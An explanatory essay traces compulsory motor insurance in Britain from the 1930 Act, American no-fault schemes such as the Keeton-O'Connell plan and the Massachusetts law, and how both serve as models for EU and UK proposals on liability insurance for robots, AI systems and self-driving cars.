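# Compulsory and no-fault motor insurance as models for mandatory AI liability insurance

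## Compulsory liability insurance and the British Act of 1930

Compulsory motor insurance is a legal duty to hold insurance before driving on a public road. Denmark adopted it in 1918, Britain in 1930, and much of Western Europe by the end of the 1950s. It is the best-known insurance mandate, so people who want the makers or users of robots and AI systems to insure against the harm those systems cause often start with it. Others start with no-fault insurance, an American scheme of the 1960s and 1970s that pays many crash victims regardless of who was to blame. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1930 is the simpler model, but it left many gaps, and Parliament and the insurers closed most of them over the next sixteen years.

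In the 1920s, a person hit by a car in Britain could win a lawsuit against the driver and still collect nothing if the driver had no money or insurance. An MP, Mr Briant, raised such cases in November 1928 and asked the Minister of Transport, Colonel Ashley, to require every licence holder to have insurance. Ashley replied that a general scheme "would involve great difficulties", according to Hansard (1928), the parliamentary record. He was willing to require insurance only for buses and coaches.

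Meanwhile, road accidents rose from 27,161 in 1909 to 147,582 in 1928, with more than 6,000 deaths in the later year, according to the Spectator's *Safer Roads* (1929). In *Compulsory Liability Insurance Under the British Road Traffic Acts*, the legal scholar Francis Deak compared London with New York, which had about the same population. In 1929 New York had 671,000 cars and London about 200,000, not counting motorcycles, yet London had nearly as many road deaths.

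British courts decided these claims by fault liability, under which an injured person can recover damages only by showing that someone else was careless. (Under strict liability, people must pay for harm they have caused even if they were not careless.) Neither rule helps an injured person much if the driver is judgment-proof, meaning that he or she has too few assets to pay the damages he or she may owe. Liability insurance, also called third-party insurance, addresses this problem by paying what the policyholder legally owes to people he or she has injured. First-party insurance, such as a fire policy on a house, pays the insured person's own losses and does not compensate other people the driver injures.

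Liability insurance works by pooling risk. In an invented example, 10,000 drivers each have a 1% chance in any year of causing an injury that costs £200. Together they will cause about 100 injuries and £20,000 of losses a year, so £2 from each driver would cover the expected losses, before the insurer's expenses. The standard deviation of the number of injuries is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so in roughly nineteen years out of twenty the count falls between 80 and 120, and the cost per driver between £1.60 and £2.40. Without insurance, a driver would pay either nothing or £200. The calculation assumes that the insurer knows the 1% chance from past claims and that one driver's crash does not make another's more likely.

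A driver with £20 in the bank cannot pay a £200 judgment but can probably afford a £2 annual premium, and a mandate makes him buy the insurance. The drawback is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers counter it by charging according to risk, so a driver with a 3% chance of causing a £200 injury that year should pay £6. Frank Astill's *Compulsory Automobile Insurance in Europe* (1959) described how British insurers raised the premium, or made the driver bear the first part of each loss, if he had a bad claims record or driving convictions, or was young, old or inexperienced.

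### The case for a mandate

In 1925 Earl Russell proposed a bill to require at least £5,000 of cover on every vehicle. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Matters in Parliament* reported that he had no hope of passing it that session and mainly wanted suggestions. The Royal Commission on Transport of 1928, under Sir Arthur Griffith-Boscawen, prompted the government to act. Its first report, in July 1929, recommended that every owner of a motor vehicle provide security, "by insurance or otherwise" in Astill's summary, against legal liability for killing or injuring third parties. According to Commercial Motor's *Comments upon the Report of the Royal Commission*, the commissioners thought only cover for personal injury to third parties was necessary.

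Herbert Morrison, the Minister of Transport, told the Commons in February 1930 that in a large number of cases a court had convicted a driver of negligence or bad driving, but the victim or the victim's family had received no damages because the driver had no insurance and no means. He called this "an intolerable injustice which ought not to be allowed to exist" and said the Royal Commission had come to the same conclusion (Hansard, 1930).

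The argument for compulsory insurance was about paying victims. To reduce crashes, the government relied on policing, heavier penalties for dangerous driving and, above all, the new highway code, according to Russell, who took the bill through the Lords (Hansard, 1929).

The insurers opposed compulsion in principle but helped with the drafting, and promised not to raise premiums merely because the bill passed. They warned Russell to expect more and larger claims. In Commercial Motor's *Legislation Imminent and Impending*, a contributor with insurance experience predicted that claim costs would rise unfairly and that the state would end up running the business. The state never did, and six years later Deak found private insurers still setting their own premiums, with little complaint from motorists.

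One reason for the calm may be that the mandate changed little for most drivers. In a July debate recorded in Hansard (1930), Ashley, by then in opposition, read out an article from The Times estimating that well over 90% of motor owners, leaving aside cyclists, were already insured or rich enough to pay. British insurers had been writing motor policies since at least 1901, so Parliament was extending a working market to the drivers who had stayed out of it, and insurers could use a generation of claims to set their prices.

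### What the Act required

Part II of the Act took effect on 1 January 1931. Section 35 made it unlawful to use a motor vehicle on a road, or to cause or permit someone else to use it, without a policy or security covering that person's use. The duty therefore applied to an employer who sent out a van and an owner who lent a car. The penalty was a fine of up to £50, up to three months in prison, or both. A convicted person also lost the right to hold a driving licence for twelve months, unless the court found special reasons to order otherwise.

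Section 36 required the policy to cover any liability for death or bodily injury arising from the use of the vehicle on a road, with no upper limit. The policy did not have to cover property damage; Morrison told the Commons that death and injury would bring enough complications. An insurer that paid out for a victim treated by a hospital also had to pay the hospital's reasonable expenses, up to £25 a patient. The insurer had to issue a certificate, and a driver who could not show it to a police constable on demand had five days to produce it at a police station.

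The Act exempted anyone who kept £15,000 on deposit with the Supreme Court from buying a policy. An owner could also obtain a security of at least £5,000, or £25,000 for public service vehicles, under which an insurer or guarantee company undertook to pay if the owner failed to. Russell had in mind large operators such as the railway companies and the London General Omnibus Company, which already carried their own risks. Astill could not see why a £15,000 deposit should be enough when a policy had to be unlimited, and the objection is hard to answer. Parliament removed the deposit option only in 2019, partly because even the £500,000 then required might not cover a claim, according to Darwin CAV's *The history and future of vehicle insurance*.

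The exclusions mattered more to victims. Local and police authorities did not have to insure, and neither did users of invalid carriages or most trams. A policy did not have to cover the policyholder's own employees injured at work. Nor did it have to cover passengers, such as friends riding in a private car, unless they were carried for payment or under a contract of employment. Some insurers refused passenger cover to young drivers, and Insurance Times describes dashboard stickers warning that passengers travelled at their own risk.

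Parliament had also given insurers a say in who could drive. Ashley asked whether the insurance company would decide whether a poor man drove if he could not give a bond. "I am afraid it would," Morrison replied, and called him "the one fly in my ointment". The Act did not control prices or require insurers to accept every customer. According to Astill, himself an insurance company official, insurers almost never refused anyone outright, and offered a bare minimum policy to drivers they did not want, to avoid being the ones who kept them off the road. Drivers had no legal right to the treatment he describes.

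Everyone involved treated Part II as an experiment. Ashley wanted it to lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it. Morrison thought a time limit would only give governments an excuse to delay fixing the law, and pointed to the Motor Car Act of 1903, which was passed for three years but was still in force twenty-seven years later. Ashley withdrew the proposal, but even without a time limit, Parliament was amending the insurance rules within four years.

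### Payment for victims who could prove fault

The Act guaranteed people with a good case a defendant who could pay, but it did not change the law of liability. Morrison acknowledged that a person injured by a driver who had not been negligent would get no more than before. The claimant still had to prove the driver's carelessness and, if the driver alleged that the claimant had been careless too, to disprove it, which Deak called "a burden not easy to sustain".

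Russell quoted Safety First Association figures according to which 64% of accidents were not the fault of motorists. The number deserves some suspicion, because he was arguing against speed limits and it combines accidents caused by careless pedestrians with those caused by pure bad luck. If it was roughly right, many injured people had nothing to gain from Part II.

Lord Danesfort also tried to close this gap, with a 1932 bill that would have abolished the rules of negligence and contributory negligence (carelessness by the victim) for road accidents. The Lords passed it in May 1934, but it stalled in the Commons. The motor trade disliked it. Commercial Motor's *Whose Are the Risks of the Road* objected that the public itself demanded motor vehicles, and that a driver would find it very hard to show that a pedestrian's negligence had caused an injury.

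Britain kept its old liability rule when it made insurance compulsory, but other countries had combined compulsory insurance with stricter rules. According to Astill, a Swedish motorist had to prove that he was not at fault to any degree. Swiss law made the person in charge of a vehicle liable regardless of fault, except for acts of God and accidents that were seriously and exclusively the victim's own doing. Legislators have to choose the liability rule separately because an insurance mandate settles only whether the defendant can pay.

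### Closing the gaps

Even a victim who could prove fault might lose the insurance money if the policyholder became insolvent. In January 1927 a pedestrian won £324 from the Harrington Motor Company, whose taxicab had knocked him down. Less than three weeks later a court ordered the company to be wound up. Its insurer then paid the liquidator, and the Court of Appeal held that the payment belonged to all the company's creditors, as the textbook chapter *Brief history of the insurance obligation and interaction with the EU law* recounts. Shortly before passing the Road Traffic Act, Parliament reversed this result in the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 1930. Under the 1930 Rights against Insurers Act, an insolvent policyholder's rights against the insurer passed to the victim. The victim got no better rights than the policyholder had, so an insurer with a defence against the policyholder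 could also use it against the victim.

Insurers had many defences against claims. Section 38 of the Road Traffic Act stopped them from relying on what a policyholder did or failed to do after an accident, such as reporting it late. They could still rely on false statements in the application form and on conditions limiting how the policyholder could use the vehicle. In *Bright v. Ashfold* (1932, Lloyd's Law Reports), a motorcyclist's policy excluded third-party claims whenever he carried a passenger without a sidecar. He had carried one on the pillion, and the court held that section 38 did not invalidate the exclusion, so a pedestrian hit on that ride would have had no claim against the insurer.

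The Road Traffic Act 1934 dealt with both kinds of defence. Under Section 12, insurers could no longer refuse victims' claims because of policy restrictions on such things as the driver's age or health, the condition of the vehicle, the number of people in it, or the time and place of driving. The insurer had to pay and could then reclaim the money from its customer.

Section 10 concerned policies obtained by misstatement. Previously the victim had to sue the driver, bankrupt him and then claim against the insurer, and only then learned whether the policy was valid. From 1934 the insurer had to pay the victim's judgment unless it had not been notified of the suit within seven days of its start, had cancelled the policy before the accident, or had gone to court within three months and proved that the customer had hidden or misstated a material fact. Deak still thought this "a somewhat generous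 loophole".

Each insurer had to deposit £15,000 before selling motor insurance, but a few still collapsed in the early years, leaving victims without compensation and motorists personally liable for claims they had paid to insure against. Acts of 1933 and 1935 let the Board of Trade investigate doubtful companies and petition a court to wind them up. In 1936 the Board appointed a committee under Sir Felix Cassel, mainly because of these failures, according to The Spectator (1937). The committee reported in 1937 and proposed that companies need a Board of Trade licence to write compulsory insurance, and that the licensed insurers finance a central fund for victims left unpaid under existing law. According to Commercial Motor, representatives of the insurers would manage the fund, free of government control.

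The war delayed reform until 1946, when Parliament replaced the fixed deposit with a solvency test. An insurer's assets had to exceed its liabilities by £50,000 or by a tenth of its annual premium income from non-life insurance, whichever was greater. The insurers did not want a fund created by statute, so they set up their own, and the government accepted it in place of legislation.

Every authorised motor insurer in the country belonged to the Motor Insurers' Bureau. The bureau is a guarantee fund, which pays victims when no valid policy does and is usually financed by insurers. It closed the widest gap in the 1930 Act, which, as the companion chapter *Motor Insurers' Bureau* notes, gave nothing to a person injured by an uninsured driver. Astill explained how it worked. If the driver had no policy, the victim obtained a judgment, the bureau paid it, and the victim signed the judgment over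 so that the bureau could pursue the driver. If a policy existed but the insurer could have refused to pay, that insurer paid anyway, from its own funds. This applied even when a thief had been driving, a case for which Morrison had seen no remedy in 1930. Members financed the bureau through a levy in proportion to their motor premiums.

The right to recover from the driver was, in Astill's words, "of little material value", so insured motorists ultimately paid for uninsured ones. Nobody knew how much this cost them, because the insurers paid the claims individually and kept no shared record of them.

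Hit-and-run victims had no firm right to compensation under the 1946 agreement. The Cassel committee had feared that motorists would blame their own accidents on vehicles that did not exist. At first the bureau made voluntary payments in clear cases, and a second agreement with the government now covers accidents caused by untraced drivers.

Passengers waited longest for compulsory cover, which came in 1972, more than forty years after the Act. By then most car policies already included it. Motorcycle insurers were less prepared, and many closed their motorcycle business when they realised they would have to pay for pillion riders. Cover for property damage became compulsory in 1988. Each extension also increased what the bureau owed when a driver had no insurance. Insurance Times reports that the bureau's levy rose dramatically after 1988, which led to a national database of motor policies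 for catching uninsured drivers.

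## No-fault insurance from the Keeton-O'Connell plan to Massachusetts

Compulsory insurance in Britain did nothing for crash victims who could not prove that a driver had been careless. In their 1965 book, *Basic Protection for the Traffic Victim*, the American law professors Robert Keeton of Harvard and Jeffrey O'Connell of the University of Illinois proposed to remove the need for such proof in most crashes. The Massachusetts Senate rejected their plan in 1967, but in 1970 the state passed a no-fault law on the same principle, with much lower benefits.

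### The case against fault liability

In *The Basic Protection Plan*, a 1966 paper for actuaries, Keeton and O'Connell wrote that fault liability gave victims "too little, too late, unfairly allocated, at wasteful cost". Often a victim could not prove what had happened, or the driver had fled or had no money. People with good claims commonly waited years, especially in cities, and those with bills to pay might settle for less to get the money sooner.

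Keeton's *Basic Protection and the Future of Negligence Law* (1968) describes an accident in which liability insurance would not help the victim. An apparently healthy driver has a heart attack, and his car hits a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The driver was not careless, so neither he nor his insurer owes the pedestrian anything.

Insurers also overpaid small claims and underpaid large ones. Fighting a claim in court cost several times as much as settling it for, say, $400, so insurers settled, often with people who had lost less than $100. According to Keeton, 62% of the injury claims that insurers paid on passenger cars in one then-recent year were under $500, and 89% were under $2,000. Insurers resisted serious claims harder, and the worst-injured victims, who were least able to wait for payment, recovered the smallest share of their losses.

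The fault-based system was expensive to run. Keeton, citing research at the University of Michigan, put the net benefits to victims at less than 45 cents of each premium dollar. A US Department of Transportation report of March 1971 similarly found that the system consumed about a dollar for every dollar of net benefit. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts quoted that finding in *Pinnick v. Cleary* (1971), the case that tested the state's no-fault law.

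Keeton also concluded that motorists as a group should pay for part of the harm from crashes, because they enjoy the benefits of what the legal scholar Guido Calabresi had called a "decision for accidents". A society makes this decision when it chooses its roads, its number of cars and its rules for licensing drivers, since it can predict roughly how many people will get hurt. Under fault liability, much of the cost fell on victims who collected nothing.

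### How the plan would pay

Keeton and O'Connell wanted every car owner to buy a new kind of first-party policy. A driver hurt in his own car would claim from his own insurer, and a guest riding with him would claim from that same insurer. The policies would cover everyone injured in car accidents, up to $10,000 a person. The 1966 paper did not specify whose insurer would pay an injured pedestrian. Massachusetts later required the insurer of the car that hit the pedestrian to pay.

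The plan covered only economic losses, chiefly medical bills, lost wages and the cost of hiring someone to do an injured person's housework. It left out damage to cars because most owners already had collision insurance, which pays regardless of fault. It paid nothing for pain and suffering, although insurers had to offer optional cover of $100 to $500 a month for people too badly hurt to work.

To work out a payment, the insurer would start with the victim's losses and take off whatever he was entitled to from other sources, such as sick pay or Blue Cross health insurance. It would then take off 15% of the lost wages, because the professors expected the benefits to be tax-free, unless the victim proved that his tax saving was smaller. Last came a deductible, either $100 or 10% of the lost wages, whichever was greater. For a victim with medical bills *M*, lost wages *W* and no other benefits,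 the payment was therefore

*M* + 0.85*W* − max($100, 0.10*W*),

up to the $10,000 limit. Once lost wages passed $1,000, the insurer in effect paid the medical bills in full and 75% of the wages, which the professors reckoned at a little under 90% of take-home pay. They wanted a gap between benefits and pay so that people would go back to work. The insurer would normally pay month by month as the losses arose, rather than in one settlement years later.

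In exchange, victims lost part of their right to sue. They could not sue an insured driver if their pain and suffering was worth $5,000 or less and their other losses were $10,000 or less. In bigger cases they could sue, but the court would subtract roughly those amounts from the award, so $8,000 for pain and suffering would become $3,000. The $5,000 was the plan's tort threshold, the level of injury above which a victim under a no-fault law may still sue for pain and suffering.

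The idea resembled workers' compensation, under which employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. But Keeton and O'Connell kept private insurers, rejected fixed payments for particular injuries, and preserved jury trials for benefit claims involving at least $5,000 of economic loss.

### Why Massachusetts moved first

Massachusetts had required liability insurance since 1 January 1927, four years before the British duty took effect. By the 1950s it had the highest rate of injury claims in the country. McDonald, in *A Comparison of Auto Liability Experience Under a Compulsory Law*, counted 7.0 injury claims a year per 100 insured private cars in 1954–56, against 3.3 in Connecticut and 2.7 in New Jersey, where insurance was not compulsory. The gap in property damage claims was smaller, with 12.6 per 100 cars in Massachusetts, 9.3 in Connecticut and 8.9 in New Jersey. It seems that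 Massachusetts drivers had somewhat more crashes and that people claimed for injury in a far larger share of them.

McDonald suspected "claim consciousness", and quoted a state commission that blamed it on the mandate because if every driver has an insurer, there is always someone worth claiming from. This is plausible, but Massachusetts was the only state in the comparison with compulsory insurance, so it is hard to separate the mandate's effect from anything else peculiar to the state.

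In 1970, motor accidents accounted for 22,690 of the 35,155 civil suits filed in the state's Superior Court. Many claims were small. In a count from the mid-1950s, 53 of the 66 jury awards under $200 came from car accidents, when a jury trial cost at least $750 a day.

Premiums were also a political problem. In 1968 the legislature ordered the insurance commissioner to set compulsory rates for 1970 no higher than those of 1967. The Supreme Judicial Court struck down the order because insurers stood to lose more than $13 million (Wadsworth and Ryan, *Insurance Law*, 1971).

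The Massachusetts House passed the Keeton-O'Connell plan on 15 August 1967, but the Senate rejected it overwhelmingly after three weeks of hearings. In *The Basic Protection Plan—Panacea or Inequity* (1969), David Sargent, a law professor who had sat on the plan's advisory panel, and Philip Corboy, a Chicago trial lawyer, expressed relief at the defeat. Zedonis and Doyle (1972), in *Along for the Ride*, counted more than 350 bills on automobile liability before the legislature and described the act passed in August 1970, an election year, as a "hodgepodge of political concessions".

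### The 1971 law and *Pinnick v. Cleary*

From 1 January 1971, car owners had to carry "personal injury protection" as well as their existing liability insurance. It paid up to $2,000 to the owner, members of the household, authorised drivers, passengers and any pedestrian the car hit, whoever was to blame. It covered medical expenses for two years after the accident, replacement household services and 75% of lost wages.

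The insurer paid medical bills even if the victim's health insurance also covered them, but subtracted sick pay from the wage benefit. An owner who did not want to pay for overlapping cover could lower the premium by taking a deductible, from $250 up to the full $2,000.

A victim could still sue a careless driver for economic losses that the new benefits did not cover. To sue for pain and suffering, the victim needed more than $500 of reasonable medical expenses, or an injury that involved a fracture, death, the loss of a body part, permanent and serious disfigurement, or the loss of sight or hearing. The Massachusetts law replaced much less of the old system than the Keeton-O'Connell plan would have. Fault also still mattered between insurers, since an insurer that had paid benefits could recover them from the insurer of the driver who would otherwise have been liable.

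The act also ordered a 15% cut in premiums. Seventy insurance companies and a rating organisation challenged the cut in rates for property damage liability, where they projected a loss of more than $34 million for 1971. The Supreme Judicial Court ruled this part of the cut unconstitutional because the state could not set rates at which every insurer would apparently lose money.

Two days after the law took effect, Milton Pinnick was hurt while driving in Boston in a crash that was entirely Carl Cleary's fault. Under the old rules he could have recovered $1,565 from Cleary: $115 for medical bills, $650 for lost earnings and $800 for pain and suffering. The new law took away the $800 because his medical bills were under $500 and he had none of the injuries the law exempted. Pinnick argued that this violated his constitutional rights.

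On 29 June 1971 the court upheld the law as it applied to him. It held that nobody has a vested right to keep a rule of law unchanged, and that the legislature had good reason to act, given the crowded courts, the cost of insurance and the long delays. It also found the new benefits a reasonable substitute for what victims had lost. The judges reasoned that any driver may be at fault in some crashes and not in others, so each gives up some damages for pain and suffering but gains prompt payment and protection from similar claims by others. They applied the same reasoning to pedestrians, though a pedestrian who owns no car does not benefit from cheaper premiums.

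### One crash under three sets of rules

Suppose a driver has $400 of medical bills and $800 of lost wages after a crash that was entirely her fault. She has no health insurance, sick pay or optional cover.

Under fault liability with compulsory third-party cover, she receives nothing. Her insurer pays the people she injured.

Under the Keeton-O'Connell plan, her losses come to $1,200. Her insurer subtracts 15% of her lost wages ($120) and then the deductible, which is the larger of $100 and 10% of those wages ($80). She receives $980.

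Under the 1971 law, her insurer pays the $400 of medical bills and 75% of the wages ($600), so she receives $1,000.

The comparison changes if the other driver was to blame. Suppose, as in Pinnick's case, that her pain and suffering was worth $800.

| | She was to blame | The other driver was to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability with compulsory third-party cover | $0 | $2,000, before legal fees |
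| Keeton-O'Connell plan | $980 | $980 |
| Massachusetts law of 1971 | $1,000 | $1,000, plus up to $200 if she sues |

The $2,000 depends on her being able to prove the other driver's fault and being willing to wait. If she had good health insurance and full sick pay, she would get nothing under the plan in either case, while in Massachusetts her insurer would still pay the $400. If she was blameless, slightly more than $100 of extra treatment would take her over the Massachusetts threshold and let her sue for the $800.

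### The objections

The trial lawyers Sargent and Corboy argued that Keeton and O'Connell were financing payments to wrongdoers, including drunk drivers and fleeing criminals, by cutting what innocent victims received. They described a union member who has earned five weeks of sick leave and a $2,000 health policy in place of higher wages. If a drunk driver puts him out of work for five weeks, he collects nothing from his car insurance and cannot sue. If the drunk driver has no such benefits, his own car insurer pays him. Keeton and O'Connell saw deducting these benefits as a way to avoid paying twice for the same loss, but that does not explain why the union member should pay for two policies and collect on only one. Massachusetts addressed much of this complaint by paying medical bills in full and making the deductible optional.

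Their objection about unemployed people also applies to the Massachusetts law. In a lawsuit, an unemployed victim could recover for lost earning capacity, but no-fault insurance paid only for wages he would have earned, which might be nothing.

Critics also disputed the promised savings. Keeton had told Massachusetts that the plan would cost 25% less than the existing compulsory insurance, based on an estimate by the actuary Frank Harwayne. Robert Bailey, of Michigan's insurance bureau, found that the estimates could vary by as much as 100%. A driver with only the new policy would also have to pay for his own defence if someone sued him, so many people would want liability insurance as well.

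Insurers were divided. Richard Wolfrum, a former chief actuary at a large insurer, called the plan's cuts in benefits "shocking" and doubted they would last. But in *Pinnick*, two insurers' associations argued for the Massachusetts law, while the trial lawyers' associations and the state bar argued against it.

Another worry was that careful drivers would pay for careless ones. Zedonis and Doyle pointed out that if each insurer pays its own customers, a careful driver's insurer bears the cost of injuries someone else caused. Massachusetts reduced this effect by letting an insurer recover benefits from the other insurer. The state also added surcharges for convictions, including $40 for drunk driving and $4 for speeding.

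### What no-fault cost

Early commentators reported a 78% saving in Massachusetts, but toned down the claim after re-examining the first six months of data. Zedonis and Doyle attributed part of the saving to confusion, because people did not yet know how to claim and lawyers were telling clients to wait for the result of the constitutional challenge. Zedonis and Doyle expected claims and premiums to rise later.

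The legislature was more confident, and in 1971 it extended no-fault to property damage, ordered insurers to return unfair profits to policyholders and taxed the extra income that no-fault had brought them. Wadsworth and Ryan attribute the profit measures to the law's "apparent success" in cutting insurers' costs, though John Ryan, as the state's insurance commissioner, had an interest in that success.

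Other states followed quickly, and more than twenty eventually adopted some form of no-fault (PropertyCasualty360, *Introduction and Development*, 2025). *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents* (Hammitt and Rolph, 1985) estimated from insurance claims that modest thresholds for suing halved the number of successful tort claimants and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of them. Hammitt and Rolph found little sign that victims were inflating their bills to exceed the dollar limits.

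The savings still did not last. In 2010 James Anderson, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll of the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, reviewed four decades of no-fault insurance. Injury costs in no-fault states were 12% higher than in states that had kept ordinary fault liability in 1987, and 73% higher in 2004, Insurance Journal reported.

The main reason was medical spending. People with no-fault policies used more specialised treatment, and medical prices may have risen faster in no-fault states. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that the two groups of states had grown more alike in litigation, excess claiming and payments for pain and suffering, so no-fault had lost much of its advantage in those areas.

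The 73% figure needs careful interpretation because car insurers in no-fault states probably pay medical bills that health insurers would pay elsewhere, and the study did not measure how much of the cost had shifted from health insurers to car insurers. No-fault also pays people who would otherwise get nothing, as in the example above, and that should cost more. Finally, states with no-fault laws may differ from other states in ways unrelated to those laws.

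Evidence from repeals partly avoids that last problem. *How Does Tort Law Affect Consumer Auto Insurance Costs?* (2015) used household survey data to compare changes in spending in states that altered their law with changes over the same period in states that did not (a differences-in-differences design). Household spending on car insurance fell by 12% after a state repealed no-fault.

Colorado's figures moved in the same direction. Its insurers paid between $209 and $226 in injury claims per insured vehicle in the late 1990s, according to Insurance Journal (2008). That figure rose to $306 in 2002 and fell to $223 in 2004, after the state repealed no-fault. These numbers are good evidence that no-fault had become expensive for motorists, but they do not measure how many injured people went unpaid after repeal.

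In 2011 O'Connell replied to the critics that legislatures had set their thresholds too low to test the idea. The low thresholds explain why no-fault saved less on lawsuits than he had hoped, but they don't explain most of the rise in costs. Massachusetts let victims sue for pain and suffering after $500 of medical bills, and Hammitt and Rolph's estimates suggest that a strict threshold would have kept far more cases out of court. But the RAND researchers found that medical costs drove most of the gap, and a higher threshold would not by itself stop people from using more medical care at their insurers' expense.

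Nevada repealed its no-fault law in 1980, Georgia in 1991, Connecticut in 1994 and Colorado in 2003. Twelve states still have some version of no-fault, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What you need to know about no-fault insurance systems in the US*. Nine apply it generally: Florida, Hawaii, Kansas, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, New York, North Dakota and Utah. In Kentucky, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, motorists can choose whether to accept limits on their right to sue, usually for a lower premium.

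Florida came closest to leaving the list in 2026. Senator Grall's *SB 522* (2026) would have repealed the state's no-fault law, but the legislative session ended on 13 March without a repeal, according to Beckman (2026), a Florida injury lawyer.

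## Proposals to require insurance for robots and AI systems

Legislators and academics have tried to apply both motor models to autonomous machines. The European Parliament proposed compulsory liability cover for robots in 2017 and for high-risk AI systems in 2020, but neither proposal became law. Britain passed an Act in 2018 that makes the motor insurer pay when a self-driving car causes a crash. American scholars have based proposals on no-fault insurance, mostly for self-driving cars.

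### The case for copying motor insurance

Suppose a delivery robot swerves on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's hip. A small courier firm rents the robot from its manufacturer, and a third company supplies the navigation software and updates it every few weeks. The pedestrian is in much the same position as someone hit by a car in 1929. She had no contract with the courier firm and no chance to bargain over the risk. According to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), people harmed by AI systems often did not know the system was operating. Without a contract, they can claim only on the basis of fault, which they may be unable to prove.

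Proving fault could be harder with a robot than with a driver. A witness can see a driver run a red light but cannot see why a robot swerved. The resolution warned that the opacity of some AI systems could make it "extremely expensive or even impossible" to find out who controlled the risk, or which code, input or data caused the harm. Somebody may well have been careless, unlike in Keeton's example of the driver who has a heart attack, but the pedestrian cannot find out who.

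Even if she wins, the courier firm may be unable to pay the damages. The manufacturer probably could, but she would need separate grounds for holding it liable.

An insurance mandate alone would address only the courier's lack of money. Victims would still have to prove fault, as they did under the British Act of 1930. Most of the proposals therefore change the liability rule as well.

### The European Parliament's two resolutions

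The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was a request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. It suggested that obligatory insurance, "as is already the case, for instance, with cars", could address the difficulty of allocating responsibility for harm caused by increasingly autonomous robots. A guarantee fund would pay when there was no insurance, as the Motor Insurers' Bureau does in Britain.

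Parliament itself pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that road traffic insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. This matters in practice because a motor insurer knows that it is insuring the use of a particular car, usually by a few named people. A robot may have a manufacturer, a programmer, an owner and a user, and the resolution did not settle which of them should buy the policy. Its main text mentioned producers or owners, and its annex mentioned only producers.

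The resolution also asked the Commission to consider some ideas with no parallel in motor insurance. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users might get limited liability if they paid into a compensation fund or jointly bought insurance. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. By 2020 Parliament had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

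The 2020 resolution was much more precise, and came with a draft regulation. It justified making operators liable on the ground that they control a risk, "comparable to an owner of a car", and cited the EU's motor insurance directive when it called for mandatory cover. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, even if they had taken care or the system had acted autonomously. They would owe nothing if the cause was force majeure (an extraordinary event outside anyone's control) or if the victim was solely to blame, and less if the victim had contributed to the harm.

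The draft defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm "in a manner that is random" and beyond what people can reasonably expect. Whether the potential was significant would depend on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's autonomy, and how and where people used it. The explanatory text linked randomness to harm to people whom nobody can identify in advance, such as those near a system operating in a public square. A surgical system in a hospital, by contrast, affects particular patients who have usually consented. An annex would list every high-risk system, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

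Two kinds of operator would have to carry insurance. The frontend operator, who has some control over the system's risk and benefits from its operation, would need liability insurance. The backend operator, who continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, would need business or product liability insurance. In the pavement example, the courier firm would be the frontend operator and the software company probably the backend one. The pedestrian could recover full compensation from either, and the two would divide the cost according to how much control each had.

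Parliament capped the operator's liability at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that caused a verifiable economic loss. All victims of a single operation of a system shared the same cap. If one operation injured ten people who had each lost €500,000, their claims would total €5 million, and each would receive €200,000.

The European Parliament's caps offered injured victims less than the motor model does, since the British Act of 1930 set no upper limit on cover for injuries. Parliament set the caps partly to keep cover affordable. It acknowledged that insurers lacked data on AI risks, and it did not want high premiums to obstruct research and innovation. Victims could still bring other claims, for instance against the producer of a defective system. Parliament rejected a publicly funded compensation scheme at EU level,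 but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for disasters in which the damage far exceeded the caps.

Operators of all other AI systems would have remained liable only for fault, but they would have had to prove that they were not at fault. An operator could have done so by showing, for example, that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and regularly installed the available updates. It would still have had to pay if a hacker caused the harm and the victim could not trace the hacker or the hacker had no money. Parliament's proposal would not have required these operators to carry insurance.

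The Commission did not take up the scheme. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove but required no insurance, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, even if they were not careless. The claimant must still show that the product was defective, although a court may presume this when the technical evidence is excessively difficult to produce. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so someone harmed by an insolvent start-up's product may still collect nothing.

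### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has been in force since April 2021. It covers cars that the government lists as able to drive themselves safely at least some of the time.

Suppose a car on the list is driving itself through a town while its owner reads. The owner has an ordinary motor policy. The car fails to detect a cyclist and hits her, causing injuries valued at £100,000.

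The cyclist claims against the car's insurer. She has to show that the car at least partly caused the accident, and that nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it at the time. She does not have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. Unlike an ordinary third-party insurer, the car's insurer is liable even if the owner owes nothing.

If the cyclist was riding at night without lights, a court might reduce her damages by, say, 20%, to £80,000. Courts normally reduce damages by comparing the claimant's fault with the defendant's. Since the insurer did nothing wrong, the Act requires the court to treat the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault.

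The owner can claim for his own injuries too, which a driver who causes a crash cannot do under a third-party policy. He loses this right if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting the car drive itself when that was inappropriate. The policy may also exclude his claim if he made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update he should have known was critical to safety.

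If the owner's tampering caused the crash, the insurer still pays the cyclist and can then recover the money from him to the extent that the policy allows. Parliament had used the same approach in the Road Traffic Act 1934.

Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed the amount due to the cyclist, the insurer can claim against the manufacturer. Under section 5, anyone else who was liable to her for the accident becomes liable to the insurer in the same way. If the insurer can show that a defect in the software caused the crash, it can recover its £80,000. If it recovers more than it had to pay the cyclist, she gets the difference. If it cannot prove its case, the insurer bears the loss, and motorists eventually pay for it through their premiums.

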